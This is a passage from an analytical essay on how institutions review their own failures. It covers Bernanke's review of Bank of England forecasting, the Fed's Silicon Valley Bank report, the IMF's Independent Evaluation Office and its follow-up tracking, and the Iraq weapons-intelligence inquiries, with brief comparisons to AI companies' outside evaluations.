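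Each quarter, staff also started from the previous forecast and adjusted it for new data, which Bernanke called "incrementalism". This works well when the economy changes slowly, but it can hide a fault in the underlying model because each new forecast keeps the judgements that people added to correct earlier ones.

Bernanke's strongest criticism was of the fan charts, which the Bank had published for three decades to show how uncertain its forecasts were. They surround the main forecast with coloured bands, the widest of which should contain the outcome nine times in ten. The committee could widen a chart or tilt it towards higher or lower outcomes, and Bernanke found that little or no data or analysis supported these adjustments. He wanted the Bank to replace the charts with a discussion of risks and a record of its past errors.

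Replacing fan charts with verbal descriptions of risk solves one problem but makes the forecasts harder to check. A phrase such as "risks are to the upside" can't be scored the way a fan chart can, by checking whether nine outcomes in ten fell inside its band. Anthropic's "low" and "very low" can't be scored either. Taylor has since defended the fan charts, arguing that they at least reminded people how fragile a single forecast is, and that the faults lay in how the Bank filled them in.

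Of Bernanke's twelve recommendations, four concern data, software and models. Three concern the committee's deliberations: explaining forecast errors, rewarding staff for expertise, and considering scenarios (forecasts under different assumptions) alongside the main forecast. Four concern communication: publishing some of the scenarios, giving the main forecast less prominence, shortening the policy statement and dropping the fan charts. The twelfth is to fix the data, software and models first, because the other changes depend on them. Bernanke told MPs that he had not expected his recommendations to be so extensive, according to UK Parliament records.

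### What the terms of reference left out

In its terms of reference, the Court asked for a forward-looking review, not "an ex-post review of policy decisions". Bernanke could therefore examine the forecast that inflation would stay low, but the Court did not ask him whether the committee should have raised interest rates sooner. He did compare when seven central banks began raising rates, and with hindsight all of them were slow to respond. The Bank of England started after New Zealand and Norway but before the other four. He said the comparison was only illustrative and carried no judgement.

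In November 2023, before Bernanke had finished his review, the economics consultancy Cebr called its focus on technical matters misguided in *Bank of England review into forecast failings must focus on the people* (2023). *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of responses edited by Aikman and Barwell (2024), includes one by the economist Robert Wood titled "The Bernanke Review was a huge missed opportunity". Hendry and Muellbauer (2024) were more welcoming in their contribution to the collection, *A Review of the Bernanke Report on Economic Forecasting at the Bank*. They found the report's language diplomatic but thought that the report exposed deep-seated failings, and they added a few more.

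The restriction mattered because the Bank's forecast and its policy decision are hard to separate. Several people told Bernanke that the forecast might be a "joint product" with the decision, meaning that the committee used it partly to justify its choice. The Bank used the same phrase in its reply and called this a strength when the system worked well. But if the committee's preferred interest rate influences the forecast, a reviewer who cannot assess the decision cannot fully explain the forecast's errors. Bernanke mentions the problem in a footnote but does not try to measure how often it happened.

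The National's *Outmoded Bank of England boss Bailey given a lifeline* (2024) compared the arrangement to newspapers marking their own work. Bernanke came from outside the Bank but had been a central banker himself. He brought his own research assistant, but most of his support came from the Bank's Independent Evaluation Office, an internal unit (the IMF has a more independent body with the same name). The unit led the case studies and coordinated data collection on other central banks.

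He did have excellent access. He and his team conducted about 60 interviews, including with every current member of the committee, and he sat in on the meetings where it made its November 2023 decision. His criticism of the tools is blunt, which suggests that the Bank's staff did not soften it. But they had reasons to welcome it, since criticism of old software supports the case for a larger budget in a way that criticism of the committee's judgement does not. This is one reason the terms of reference mattered more than who did the staff work.

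### Recommendations that came back

Earlier reviewers had told the Bank some of this before. David Stockton, a former Fed economist, reviewed its forecasting in 2012. By Bernanke's account, several of Stockton's points were still relevant twelve years later:

| Stockton in 2012 | What Bernanke found in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Forecasts changed too incrementally | The same problem |
| Publish alternative scenarios | The Bank published two in 2015 and several in 2021–22, but never made a regular practice of it |
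| Points about careers and expertise | Staff still thought that changing jobs was the best route to promotion |
| Let the committee vote on the forecast | The Bank did not adopt this |

The Bank had also dropped some useful practices. A few staff remembered "forecast challenge" meetings for airing alternative views, and Bernanke now recommended something similar. The Independent Evaluation Office had reviewed the forecasting record in 2015. Staff reports from that year on forecast errors, which the Bank released in 2024, were more detailed and quantitative than the summaries it was still publishing.

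The econometrician Adrian Pagan conducted an even earlier review in 2003, which Bernanke does not cite. The Bank has since replaced its central model twice, the second time with COMPASS. A new model evidently does not stay good for long unless people have time to maintain it, so Bernanke's recommendation on maintenance may matter more than the one on replacing COMPASS.

Kevin Warsh's 2014 review of the Bank's transparency was more successful, and the Bank adopted several of his proposals. It now holds eight policy meetings a year instead of twelve, publishes the minutes on the day of the decision, and releases transcripts after eight years. The committee could make each of these changes with a single decision, and any outsider could see whether it had. Acting on Stockton's point about incrementalism was harder because staff who were already short of time had to question their own work every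 quarter, and outsiders could not easily tell when they stopped.

### What the Bank promised and what it delivered

The Bank of England (2024) published its response on the same day as the review. The Bank said it was "committed to action on all 12" recommendations, listed six areas of work, and promised regular reports to the Court and a public update by the end of the year. That November the deputy governor, Clare Lombardelli, set out the reform programme in *Managing the present, shaping the future*. However, a commitment to "action" is looser than an acceptance, and the Bank did not say how it would carry out many of the recommendations or when it would finish any of them.

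In its 2026 annual report the Bank of England (2026) wrote that it had made good progress during the year, with more to come. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November shows some of the results. Taken together with Taylor's speech and the forecast evaluation, these documents give the following picture:

| Bernanke's recommendation | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Modernize data and software | Under way since early 2023, before the review |
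| Replace or thoroughly revamp COMPASS | Staff have updated it, with better treatment of energy, and it was still the core model in January 2026 |
| Improve the modelling of wages, prices and expectations | Still listed as future work in January 2026 |
| Explain forecast errors | First evaluation published in January 2026, with its computer code |
| Reward expertise among staff | Promised in 2024 |
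| Use and publish scenarios | Three published in April 2026 |
| Give the main forecast less prominence | Now a baseline that a majority of the committee finds reasonable, and left out altogether in April 2026 |
| Shorten the policy statement | About 260 words in November 2026, compared with an average of 920 in 2023 |
| Drop the fan charts | Taylor describes them as part of the past |

The policy statement is now shorter than the 2023 average for any of the six central banks that Bernanke used for comparison. As with Warsh's proposals, the Bank has moved fastest on the changes that readers can see, although Bernanke had advised improving the tools first and being cautious about communication. The Bank may have found a report quicker to redesign than a model, and the scenarios do require some of the new capacity. But in January 2026 it still had work to do on wages and inflation expectations,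 the subjects most closely connected with the errors that energy prices could not explain.

The longest-lasting problem has been incremental forecasting. In June 2026 Taylor complained that the Bank had built every forecast on the previous one, so that distortions accumulated. He said that from February 2025 to February 2026 inflation was consistently lower and the economy consistently weaker than forecast. He attributed this partly to the assumption that interest rates would follow market prices, which Bernanke had also criticized. Taylor is one of nine committee members and favours a different way of setting that assumption, but Stockton had made much the same complaint about incremental forecasts 14 years earlier.

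A new energy shock is now testing the reforms. With conflict in the Middle East in its ninth month, inflation reached 3.5% in September 2026, and in November the Bank expected it to reach about 5% by the middle of 2027. If that forecast is wrong, the Bank's staff can rerun it with actual energy prices, as they did for 2022, to see whether the improved model handles energy better than the old one.

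### The Fed reviews its own supervision

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023. This was the second-largest bank failure in American history at the time. On 13 March the Federal Reserve (2023) announced that Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, would lead a review and publish it by 1 May. He published it on 28 April, along with supervisory records that are normally confidential.

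The Federal Reserve (2023) summarized the findings under four headings, of which the first three were:

1. The bank's directors and managers failed to manage their risks.
2. Fed supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew.
3. When supervisors did find weaknesses, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them.

The fourth was that a change in supervisory policy had lowered standards and made supervision less effective. Barr linked this to a 2018 law that loosened rules for medium-sized banks, and to how the Fed had applied the law.

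Two of these findings are plain admissions of fault, more than many self-reviews contain. In a preliminary review published the same day, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found that supervisors had identified problems but had not escalated them in time. The Fed's inspector general reported in September 2023 that supervision had not kept up with the bank's growth and complexity. An outsider can be fairly confident that supervision fell short, because three sets of reviewers reached that conclusion and it embarrasses the Fed.

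The fourth finding is more doubtful. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, the blogger bankregblog thought the report's most interesting conclusions were also its "most nebulous" and gave this finding as the example. The report's claim about the effect of the looser rules was cautious. According to a passage quoted in RegReport's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023; EGRRCPA is the 2018 law), stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", though they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

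American Action Forum's *A mea culpa from the Fed on the failure of Silicon Valley* credits the Fed with being unflinching about its supervisors but objects that it blamed the 2018 law instead of inflation and its own interest rate rises. The Forum, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, had a reason to defend the law, but its complaint about the review's scope is fair. Barr had asked for a review of the rules, the supervision and the supervisors' tools, and the report treated the economy, including the Fed's decisions on interest rates, as background. The Bank of England's terms of reference had a similar effect, so both central banks exposed their technical staff to criticism but left out the decisions of the committees that set interest rates.

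Barr had reasons to criticize the Fed's past decisions, which is a less obvious problem in a self-review than leniency. He had taken office only in July 2022, while the review covered the period from 2017, so many of the decisions he criticized were his predecessors'. He also wanted stricter rules, and Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse* reports that the review signalled a coming overhaul of the rules for medium-sized lenders. Barr may have been right about the 2018 changes, but an outsider with no programme to promote would have been more convincing about them.

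### What speed gained and cost

Barr finished his review in seven weeks. Bernanke took more than eight months from the announcement of his, and Haddon-Cave took nearly two years. Barr's speed let him present the findings of what he called "my review" to the Senate on 18 May (Barr, 2023), while legislators were still deciding how to respond. He was also in charge of the supervisors who had to change their methods, so he could begin without waiting for anyone to accept his recommendations.

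Releasing the records did more to make up for Barr's lack of independence than any assurance could have, because readers could compare what supervisors had written about the bank with what he said they had written. Blog posts examining the report appeared the same day. The Fed could release records more easily than Anthropic or OpenAI could, since a failed bank has few commercial secrets left to protect.

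The haste limited what the report covered. The Federal Reserve (2023) explained in its preface that the report does not review events after 8 March, including the bank's closure two days later. It therefore does not assess how well the authorities handled the final run on the bank.

A quick review also suited some questions better than others. In a few weeks, a team can read supervisors' letters and learn when they noticed a problem and what they told the bank to do about it. It takes longer to establish that a change of attitude at the top made examiners hesitate, because the evidence is mostly in people's memories. This was Barr's vaguest finding, and the one for which seven weeks was least adequate. Haddon-Cave had far longer to support his similar claim about the Nimrod's project team.

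The promised remedies were also uneven. According to Arnold & Porter's *Federal Reserve, California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation Reports on Failure* (2023), Barr's covering letter lists changes that the Fed "needs to" make, "has begun" to make or "should" make. Only the changes already begun could be checked immediately, and Barr was responsible for making the rest, which he had proposed himself.

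Barr called his review "a first step", and it worked reasonably well as one because others investigated further without needing his permission. California's banking regulator published its own report on 8 May, and federal law requires the inspector general to examine any bank failure that causes a large loss to the deposit insurance fund. Bernanke's review was more thorough and more independent, but the Bank of England itself has since done most of the public checking of the review's results.

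## The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office

Bernanke and Stockton left the Bank of England after reporting, so neither was there to see what it did with their advice. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors its member countries' economies and lends to those in financial trouble, had the same problem in the 1990s, when it hired outside evaluators one subject at a time. Kaberuka, Chia and Meyersson explain in *Time for a reboot at a critical time for multilateralism* (2018) that those evaluators did not always understand how the IMF worked, and that nobody stayed to monitor the follow-up. In 2001 the IMF created a permanent reviewer, the Independent Evaluation Office (IEO).

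### How the office is protected

The IEO reports to the IMF's Executive Board, whose directors represent the member countries, and not to the managing director and other managers who run the institution. These are the main rules in the IEO's *Terms of Reference*:

| Subject | Rule | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Director | The Board appoints the director for one six-year term, after which the director can never join the IMF's regular staff | The Board can extend the term by a year or dismiss the director at any time |
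| Budget | The director proposes it and the Board approves it, outside management's budget process | The IMF's spending controls apply |
| Documents | The director has a right to information from management and staff | Lawyers' privileged advice is exempt, and the office needs consent to disclose a country's confidential information |
| Publication | The office alone drafts its reports, with a strong presumption of prompt publication | The Board can decide otherwise in exceptional circumstances |
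| Scope | The director chooses the topics | The office should avoid interfering with operations, including current programmes |

Management can comment on a report but cannot edit it, and the IMF publishes the comments alongside the report. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, both kept some power to remove material from METR's reviews. The ban on later IMF employment also matters, because a director who hoped for a senior job there would have a reason to be lenient with the people who could offer it.

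The office is less protected from the Board, which approves its budget and can dismiss its director. The Board also approves the IMF's loans, so it is partly responsible for the decisions the office reviews.

According to the IEO's own history, the rule against interfering with current programmes dates from the office's creation, when Board members worried that an evaluation might disrupt sensitive loan negotiations. The rule's wording is vague enough that someone could argue all IMF work is current. The World Bank's evaluators, by contrast, may examine projects still under way.

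The office is small. It proposed a budget of about $6.8 million for 2023, and IEO's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) describes its budget as flat in real terms since 2010. It can complete about two full evaluations a year. In 2018 only three of its fifteen employees had a guaranteed right to return to the IMF's staff. That is good for independence, but it also reflects how little IMF economists want to work there. In 2017 only 8% of those surveyed thought a spell at the office would help their careers. (The Bank of England lends its own evaluation office two staff members every year.)

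IMF staff have also become less convinced that the office is independent. In 2017, 76% of survey respondents gave it one of the top two ratings for independence. About 60% did so in the survey for García-Silva, Sembene and Jin's *Managing Risks through Transparent Accountability* (2024). Only 158 people answered the later survey, so the drop may partly reflect who replied. But the 2024 panel also found no written record of why the office had chosen some topics and rejected others, and over 80% of respondents thought management had at least some influence on the choice.

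### Why the IMF missed the financial crisis

The IEO's best-known evaluation, *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (Lamdany and Wagner, 2011), covers 2004 to 2007, when the IMF failed to warn its members about the risks that led to the global financial crisis. Lamdany and Wagner led a team that read internal and published documents, interviewed IMF staff and national officials, held focus groups and workshops, and surveyed staff in the IMF's country departments.

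The Independent Evaluation Office examined whether the IMF had noticed the growing risks before the 2008 financial crisis and told anyone about them. It did not criticize the IMF for failing to predict the crisis or its timing. The office openly used hindsight, explaining that its purpose was to learn lessons, not to hold people accountable. Hindsight can help identify which warnings would have mattered, but it cannot show that anyone could have given them at the time.

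Their best evidence on that point comes from people who gave such warnings. In August 2005 the IMF's chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, told a conference of central bankers that financial innovation could leave countries more exposed to turmoil and that a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks. The IMF put his speech on its website but did not follow up on it in its work programme or its main publications. That spring, a Board member had described the staff's favourable assessment as "merely" the calm before the storm. By mid-2006 American newspapers were reporting widely on the housing bubble.

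The IMF's main message remained optimistic. In April 2006 its economists wrote that a slowing American housing market would probably have a limited effect on the financial sector. A year later they forecast continued strong growth and thought global risks had declined. They had repeatedly warned about a different danger, a disorderly fall in the dollar, but when the crisis came, investors bought dollars for safety. The IMF had also recommended that other advanced countries follow the American and British approach to finance.

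Lack of data was not the main reason. Teams studying the advanced economies usually received the information they asked for, and the IMF's economists ignored or misread much of what they had. The IEO instead identified several failures in how people thought and worked together:

- **Groupthink.** The staff were a close-knit group of macroeconomists who believed that markets would largely discipline themselves and that rich countries were unlikely to have crises. They were also reluctant to contradict the large, well-informed central banks of those countries.
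- **Silos.** Departments did not share information or seek advice from one another. Almost half of the respondents in country departments seldom or never used the IMF's own report on global financial stability, which had described some of the risks.
- **Self-censorship.** Several senior staff thought that strong dissent could "ruin one's career". A majority of respondents said their research and its conclusions had to be in line with the IMF's views.

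Both survey results come from a separate IEO evaluation of the IMF's research, published later the same year. They support the interviews, but staff who said their research had to conform may not have been discouraged from warning about banks. Evidence about political pressure was mixed. Staff working on the United States reported no overt pressure to change their message, while those working on some other large economies said officials pushed them to tone down criticism. Some staff censored themselves without being asked because they believed management would side with the government in a dispute.

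Lamdany and Wagner's method may have led them to understate some of this. They compared what different sources told them and discarded unusual views unless they found other evidence for them. This sensibly avoids relying on one person's grievance, but it may exclude important views in a study of suppressed dissent.

In his foreword, Moises Schwartz, the office's director, wrote that the managing director and the Board broadly agreed with the report and that staff debated it vigorously. The report was relatively easy to accept because it did not single out individuals for blame, many economists outside the IMF had made the same mistake, and Dominique Strauss-Kahn, then managing director, had taken office only in November 2007. Reviewers had also been pointing out many of these weaknesses for over a decade.

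### What insiders and outsiders said about Greece

In May 2010 the IMF and the other euro countries agreed to lend to Greece, on condition that the government cut spending and raised taxes. The European Commission and the European Central Bank helped the IMF negotiate and monitor the programme. The IMF's own staff evaluated this programme in 2013, three years before the IEO did, and acknowledged "notable failures". They compared the original projections with what happened:

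| | Projected in 2010 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output, 2009 to 2012 | 5.5% | 17% |
| Unemployment in 2012 | 15% | 25% |

Output fell about three times as much as projected. The staff also admitted that Greece's debt had not met the IMF's usual test, which required a high probability that the country could repay. The IMF had changed the test so that it could lend anyway, because it feared that the crisis would spread. The staff thought an earlier restructuring of the debt, in which lenders accept smaller or later repayments, would have been better for Greece, but the euro countries had ruled one out.

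Some of the forecast error came from underestimating how much austerity would reduce output. The "fiscal multiplier" is the ratio of lost output to the cut in government borrowing that caused it. Cuts worth 4% of national income reduce output by 2% if the multiplier is 0.5, but by 6% if it is 1.5. A forecaster who assumed 0.5 when the true figure was 1.5 would therefore be four percentage points too optimistic.

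Olivier Blanchard, then the IMF's chief economist, and his colleague Daniel Leigh tested for this in a 2013 paper on growth forecasts and fiscal multipliers. They compared planned austerity with errors in growth forecasts across 26 European economies, using in essence

growth forecast error = *a* + *b* × planned austerity.

If forecasters had used the right multiplier, countries that planned more austerity would not have had systematically worse forecast errors, and *b* would have been about zero. Blanchard and Leigh found that *b* was about −1.1 for forecasts made early in the crisis, which means output was about 1% lower than forecast for every 1% of national income in planned cuts. If forecasters assumed a multiplier of about 0.5, the true one was around 1.6.

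A larger multiplier is plausible for those years because interest rates were already close to zero, so central banks could do little to offset the cuts. The relationship was weaker in later forecasts, perhaps because forecasters had learned from their mistakes. A larger multiplier cannot explain the whole Greek error, since Greece also had a banking crisis, political turmoil and reforms that the government did not carry out. The result is still one of the frankest admissions by insiders in any of these cases, because it came from the IMF's most senior economist and concerned an assumption behind the IMF's advice.

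The IEO published its evaluation, *The IMF and the Crises in Greece, Ireland, and Portugal*, in July 2016. The IEO agreed with the staff that the growth forecasts had been too optimistic and that Greece's debt had been a problem from the start. It also criticized how the IMF had made its decisions, which the staff had largely not addressed. The IMF had changed its lending test without the usual deliberation by the Board. Its arrangement with the two European institutions had exposed its technical judgements to political pressure. Before the crisis, many of its economists had also assumed that euro countries could not suddenly lose funding as poorer countries had.

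The staff admitted that the numbers and the debt judgement were wrong, while the outsiders asked who had decided to go ahead and whether they had followed the rules. The staff had less freedom to discuss those questions, because they concerned their own managers and the governments that own the IMF. Christine Lagarde, then managing director, supported the principle that the IMF's technical analysis should be independent, but she did not accept that the IEO had shown that there was political interference in it.

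The IEO also complained that it could not fully answer its own questions, because many documents had been prepared outside the regular channels and it could not find written records on some sensitive matters. In some cases it could not establish who had made a decision or what information that person had. The office's right to documents was of little use if nobody had kept a record or put it where an evaluator could find it.

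Kaberuka and colleagues also heard different views inside the IMF on whether evaluating Greece while the country was still in difficulty broke the rule about current programmes. The Board let the evaluation proceed, and management reminded staff in writing to cooperate fully. By April 2017 the office was establishing a new protocol for sharing information, according to *Independent evaluation at the IMF* (2017), notes published by the Bretton Woods Project, a British group that scrutinizes the IMF and the World Bank.

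Kaberuka and colleagues wanted the Board to clarify the rule, but the wording stayed the same. The office has since tested the rule's limits by publishing an evaluation of the IMF's response to COVID-19 in 2023, while the pandemic was still affecting economies. García-Silva and colleagues recommended more early evaluations. They accepted that judging the results of a loan programme during negotiations would be much more disruptive than checking whether the IMF had given a new initiative enough staff.

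### From a recommendation to a closed action

The Board set up the present follow-up system in 2007, after the first outside evaluation of the IEO had criticized the lack of one. It works as follows:

1. The Board discusses an evaluation and decides which recommendations to endorse. The managing director chairs the meeting and sums up what the Board decided.
2. Management and staff write a management implementation plan, which divides the endorsed recommendations into actions and gives each a responsible department and a target date. The IEO can comment on whether the plan does what it recommended.
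3. Each year the IMF's internal auditors check the open actions and write a periodic monitoring report.
4. The Board reviews the report and endorses its assessment of which actions staff can close.

The managing director's role in the first step creates a conflict of interest, because the recommendations concern the people he or she manages. In 2018 the strategy department typically drafted the summary, even though evaluations often concerned its own work. The 2013 outside panel had wanted the chair of the Board's evaluation committee to take over, but the Board refused. Kaberuka and colleagues thought the conflict was manageable because Board members check the summary closely, but still recommended moving the drafting to the IMF's secretary. The auditors had already taken over the annual monitoring from the strategy department in 2014 to reduce a similar conflict.

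The latest figures come from the IMF's *Fifteenth Periodic Monitoring Report on the Status of Management Implementation Plans* (2025), which the Board discussed in November 2025:

| Status | Actions |
|---|---|
| Closed during the year | 24 |
| Open and not yet due | 8 |
| Overdue | 16 |
| Total | 48 |
| Dropped | No separate total |

The backlog has shrunk considerably since the year before, when the auditors assessed 91 actions (IMF, 2024). Staff closed half of the outstanding actions in 2025 and 54% in 2024, compared with an average of 35% a year over the previous seven reports. But delays are still a problem. Eleven of the 16 overdue actions became overdue during the year, and two were waiting for a review of loan programme design that the IMF had postponed from the 2025 financial year to 2026–27.

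Without a total for dropped actions, the completion rate is harder to interpret. The IMF describes all 24 closed actions as implemented, but its definition of "closed" also includes actions that nobody carried out, provided there is "proper justification". Staff therefore no longer have to work on half of the actions, but they may have implemented fewer than half. Some Board members expressed concern about a retired action on the number of women and people from underrepresented countries in senior posts.

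An action can also change status quickly. In October 2025 the auditors classed one action, publishing new measures of countries' restrictions on capital flows, as overdue but progressing and expected by the end of the year. At the meeting a month later, a few Board members asked the IMF to reconsider a decision not to publish measures of this kind.

### Completing an action and changing practice

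The auditors say they do not assess whether an action solved the problem that prompted it.

Several evaluations, including the one on the financial crisis, had found that IMF economists changed countries too often to understand them well. One resulting action concerned how long mission chiefs, who lead the IMF's work on a country, stay in the job. The existing target was an average of three years. Staff argued that this target exaggerated the importance of long assignments and proposed an additional one, that at least 80% of assignments should last two years or more. The action is now closed, although the IMF could meet the new target with an average of only 1.8 years if 80% of mission chiefs stayed for two years and the rest for one. The IEO doubted that the new target did enough to ensure continuity, and Board members broadly agreed.

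Another closed action was meant to improve how economists hand over their work on a country to their successors. The IMF put guidelines and templates for this on its internal website, but staff behaviour changed only partly. Surveys found that mission chiefs' experience had improved, while more junior economists still had difficulties. The auditors expected wider compliance to take time because it would "require staff behavioral change".

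Some actions have the opposite problem and are so broad that nobody can finish them. The 2011 evaluation led to an action on strengthening incentives to "speak truth to power", which Kaberuka and colleagues cited seven years later as an example of why items stay open. Staff could have easily completed a narrower action, such as holding a seminar on dissent, without becoming more willing to contradict powerful officials. The panel suggested tracking cultural changes separately for several years, using interviews, surveys and evidence from the IMF's work, instead of marking them open or closed.

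Few people have checked whether the problems found in 2011 went away. IEO's *Recurring Issues from a Decade of Evaluation* (2014) still listed silos and weak attention to risk among the problems evaluators kept finding. Three years is a short time to change an institution's culture, but reviewers had been describing the silos since before the crisis.

The outside panels that evaluate the IEO have reached similar conclusions each time:

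| Panel | Main criticism of the follow-up | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Nobody tracked recommendations systematically | Implementation plans and annual monitoring began in 2007 |
| 2013 | The Board took too little ownership, and management had conflicts of interest | Internal auditors took over the monitoring |
| 2018 | Long delays, and change only in "measured activity" | The Board sorted 24 stalled actions into categories, and staff later rewrote eight |
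| 2024 | Still too bureaucratic, with too little ownership by the Board and staff | The Board adopted a system for assessing the risks of delays in 2025 |

Bretton Woods Project's *IEO* (2013) reported that the second panel found the follow-up process "not working well". The third panel, in 2018, was the harshest. Of the 96 actions under review, 42 were open, and 32 of those faced problems that needed management or the Board to intervene. Senior staff could name only a few evaluations that had made a real difference, among them the 2011 report on the crisis. Only 19% of staff surveyed thought the office was effective at helping the IMF learn, while nearly half thought it was effective at supporting the Board's oversight.

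These panels have some ties to the IMF. All three members of the 2018 panel had served as IMF governors or on its Board, according to Bretton Woods Project's *Independent evaluations continue to lack traction at IMF* (2018). Their criticism suggests that this did not make them lenient. They blamed the Board for not holding management to account, management for not persuading senior staff that evaluations mattered, and the IEO for writing long reports with recommendations that were hard to apply. Attendance figures support their criticism of the Board. Well over 80% of directors and their deputies usually attended meetings on important policies and countries, but meetings on only two of the eight IEO reports from 2013 to 2017 drew more than 80%.

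The office has had some effect, even though the same criticisms have recurred. Each panel led to some improvement in the follow-up, the completion rate has risen, and the IEO finds the auditors' recent results encouraging. But most of these improvements made it easier to see whether staff had finished an action. In the 2024 survey, more than 30% of respondents still judged management ineffective at implementing the office's recommendations.

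Other institutions can also score highly while changing little. According to Devex's *World Bank failing to follow watchdog advice, says IEG report*, the World Bank rated its progress as "substantial or above" on more than 90% of the actions that followed from its own evaluators' advice. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive and now managing director of the IMF, saw this as positive. But both managers and evaluators called the tracking a "box-ticking exercise", and the evaluators found many of the actions too unambitious to achieve what they had recommended.

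The IMF's auditors think the IEO should judge whether completed actions worked. The 2024 panel decided that assessing the implementation of particular recommendations was outside its role. The IEO publishes short updates that return to an earlier evaluation several years later, which is the closest the IMF comes to such a check. García-Silva and colleagues list five updates from 2017 to 2019 and none from 2020 to 2023. They also recommended that the office produce only short and full evaluations, which would leave no separate category for the updates.

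## The inquiries into intelligence on Iraqi weapons

The IMF's economists missed a real danger. In 2002 American and British intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake when they reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most of the American agencies also believed that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Both governments used these reports to argue for the invasion of Iraq, which began in March 2003. The invaders found no stocks of such weapons. Official inquiries spent much of the next thirteen years examining how the agencies had gone wrong and, more slowly, how politicians had used their reports.

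### What the agencies claimed

The main American document was a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative assessment that US intelligence agencies produce jointly. *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of a later Senate report, explains that members of Congress requested it in September 2002, during the debate about military action. The agencies had never written an estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, biological and chemical), and they issued this one in October.

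In the estimate's *Key Judgments* (2002), the agencies stated how confident they were in some of their claims. After the invasion the Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team, searched the country:

| Judgement in October 2002 | Confidence | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq has banned chemical and biological weapons and missiles | High | No stocks of chemical or biological weapons, though some missiles exceeded the permitted range |
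| Iraq is continuing, and in some areas expanding, its weapons programmes | High | No active nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme |
| Iraq has no nuclear weapon but is likely to have one by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | No weapon, and no renewed programme to build one |

The last judgement combined two claims under one level of confidence, and only the first was right.

The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented because it thought the evidence was inadequate to show that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Most agencies believed Iraq was buying high-strength aluminium tubes to build centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The bureau thought the tubes were far more likely to be for artillery rockets, which proved correct.

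The public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), was worded more confidently than the classified text, which begins "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes. The public version omits "We judge that" and so presents an opinion as a fact.

Tony Blair's government had published its own dossier on 24 September. Blair wrote in the foreword that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The dossier also claimed that Iraq could use such weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, points out that Blair did not say this claim referred to short-range battlefield weapons, whose readiness would mainly have helped Iraq defend itself against a sudden attack.

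### What each inquiry could ask

Neither government was eager to investigate. Peter Hennessy, in an essay for the British Academy, argues that it took two surprises to produce the first British inquiries. A weapons expert killed himself in July 2003, and the following January President George W. Bush decided to set up an American inquiry. The main inquiries had very different terms:

| Inquiry | Who set it up | What it covered | Main conclusion |
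|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Intelligence Committee, first phase (2004) | The committee | The agencies' work | The evidence did not support most of the key judgements, or the agencies overstated them |
| Butler Review (2004) | Blair's government | Collection, assessment and use of intelligence | The dossier lost important warnings, but nobody deliberately distorted the evidence |
| Silberman–Robb commission (2005) | Bush | The agencies' work on Iraq and other countries | The agencies were wrong about almost everything but believed what they reported |
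| Senate committee, second phase (2006–08) | The committee | Included officials' public statements | Some statements went well beyond the intelligence |
| Chilcot inquiry (2016) | Gordon Brown's government | British policy on Iraq from 2001 to 2009 | War was not a last resort, and officials had presented the threat with unjustified certainty |

Bush's commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, interviewed hundreds of experts and read thousands of documents. But the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) explains that the commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. It interviewed policymakers only to learn how the agencies had reached and communicated their judgements. The commission concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of those judgements but had not distorted the evidence. The analysts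 who worked on Iraq's weapons all denied that political pressure had changed their conclusions.

These findings bear on whether politicians corrupted the analysis, but not on whether they described it honestly. Although the analysts believed what they told the president, his team told the public something different about Iraq's supposed links with al-Qaeda. The agencies consistently denied having credible evidence that the two were working together, while the vice president and the defence secretary claimed solid evidence of a connection. According to Jervis, George Tenet, the CIA's director, testified that he had privately rebuked the vice president for such claims. Because the agencies were right about al-Qaeda, an inquiry into their mistakes had little reason to dwell on that subject.

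Both American parties had reasons to focus on the agencies, since blaming them protected Bush and helped Democrats who had voted for the war. The Senate committee left the administration's use of intelligence to a second phase, which stalled partly because of a dispute over documents and witnesses from a Pentagon office that had done its own intelligence work. The committee did not publish its comparison of officials' statements with the intelligence until June 2008, after Democrats had taken control of the Senate and more than three years after Bush won re-election. It found that the agencies' reports supported many of the statements about Iraq's weapons but not those suggesting a partnership with al-Qaeda.

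Lord Butler, a former head of the British civil service, had a wider remit. The Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004) reproduces his statement on the review's publication. His terms of reference included the use of intelligence but not the reasons for going to war, and the Liberal Democrats refused to take part because they thought this too narrow. Butler's committee printed extracts from the secret assessments alongside the dossier. Readers could therefore see that the Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares Britain's most important intelligence assessments, had warned about thin evidence and that the dossier had left those warnings out.

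The committee also found that Britain's tougher policy of early 2002 did not result from any new intelligence about Iraq. Butler could say little more than this about why Britain went to war, but the finding weakens the idea that faulty intelligence caused the decision.

Butler was gentle with individuals. He described the dossier's close association with the Joint Intelligence Committee as a collective misjudgement and hoped that its chairman, John Scarlett, would still take up his promotion to head MI6, the foreign intelligence service. He said the review's members knew the intelligence agencies well and admired them. Haddon-Cave, by contrast, named ten people responsible for failures over the Nimrod.

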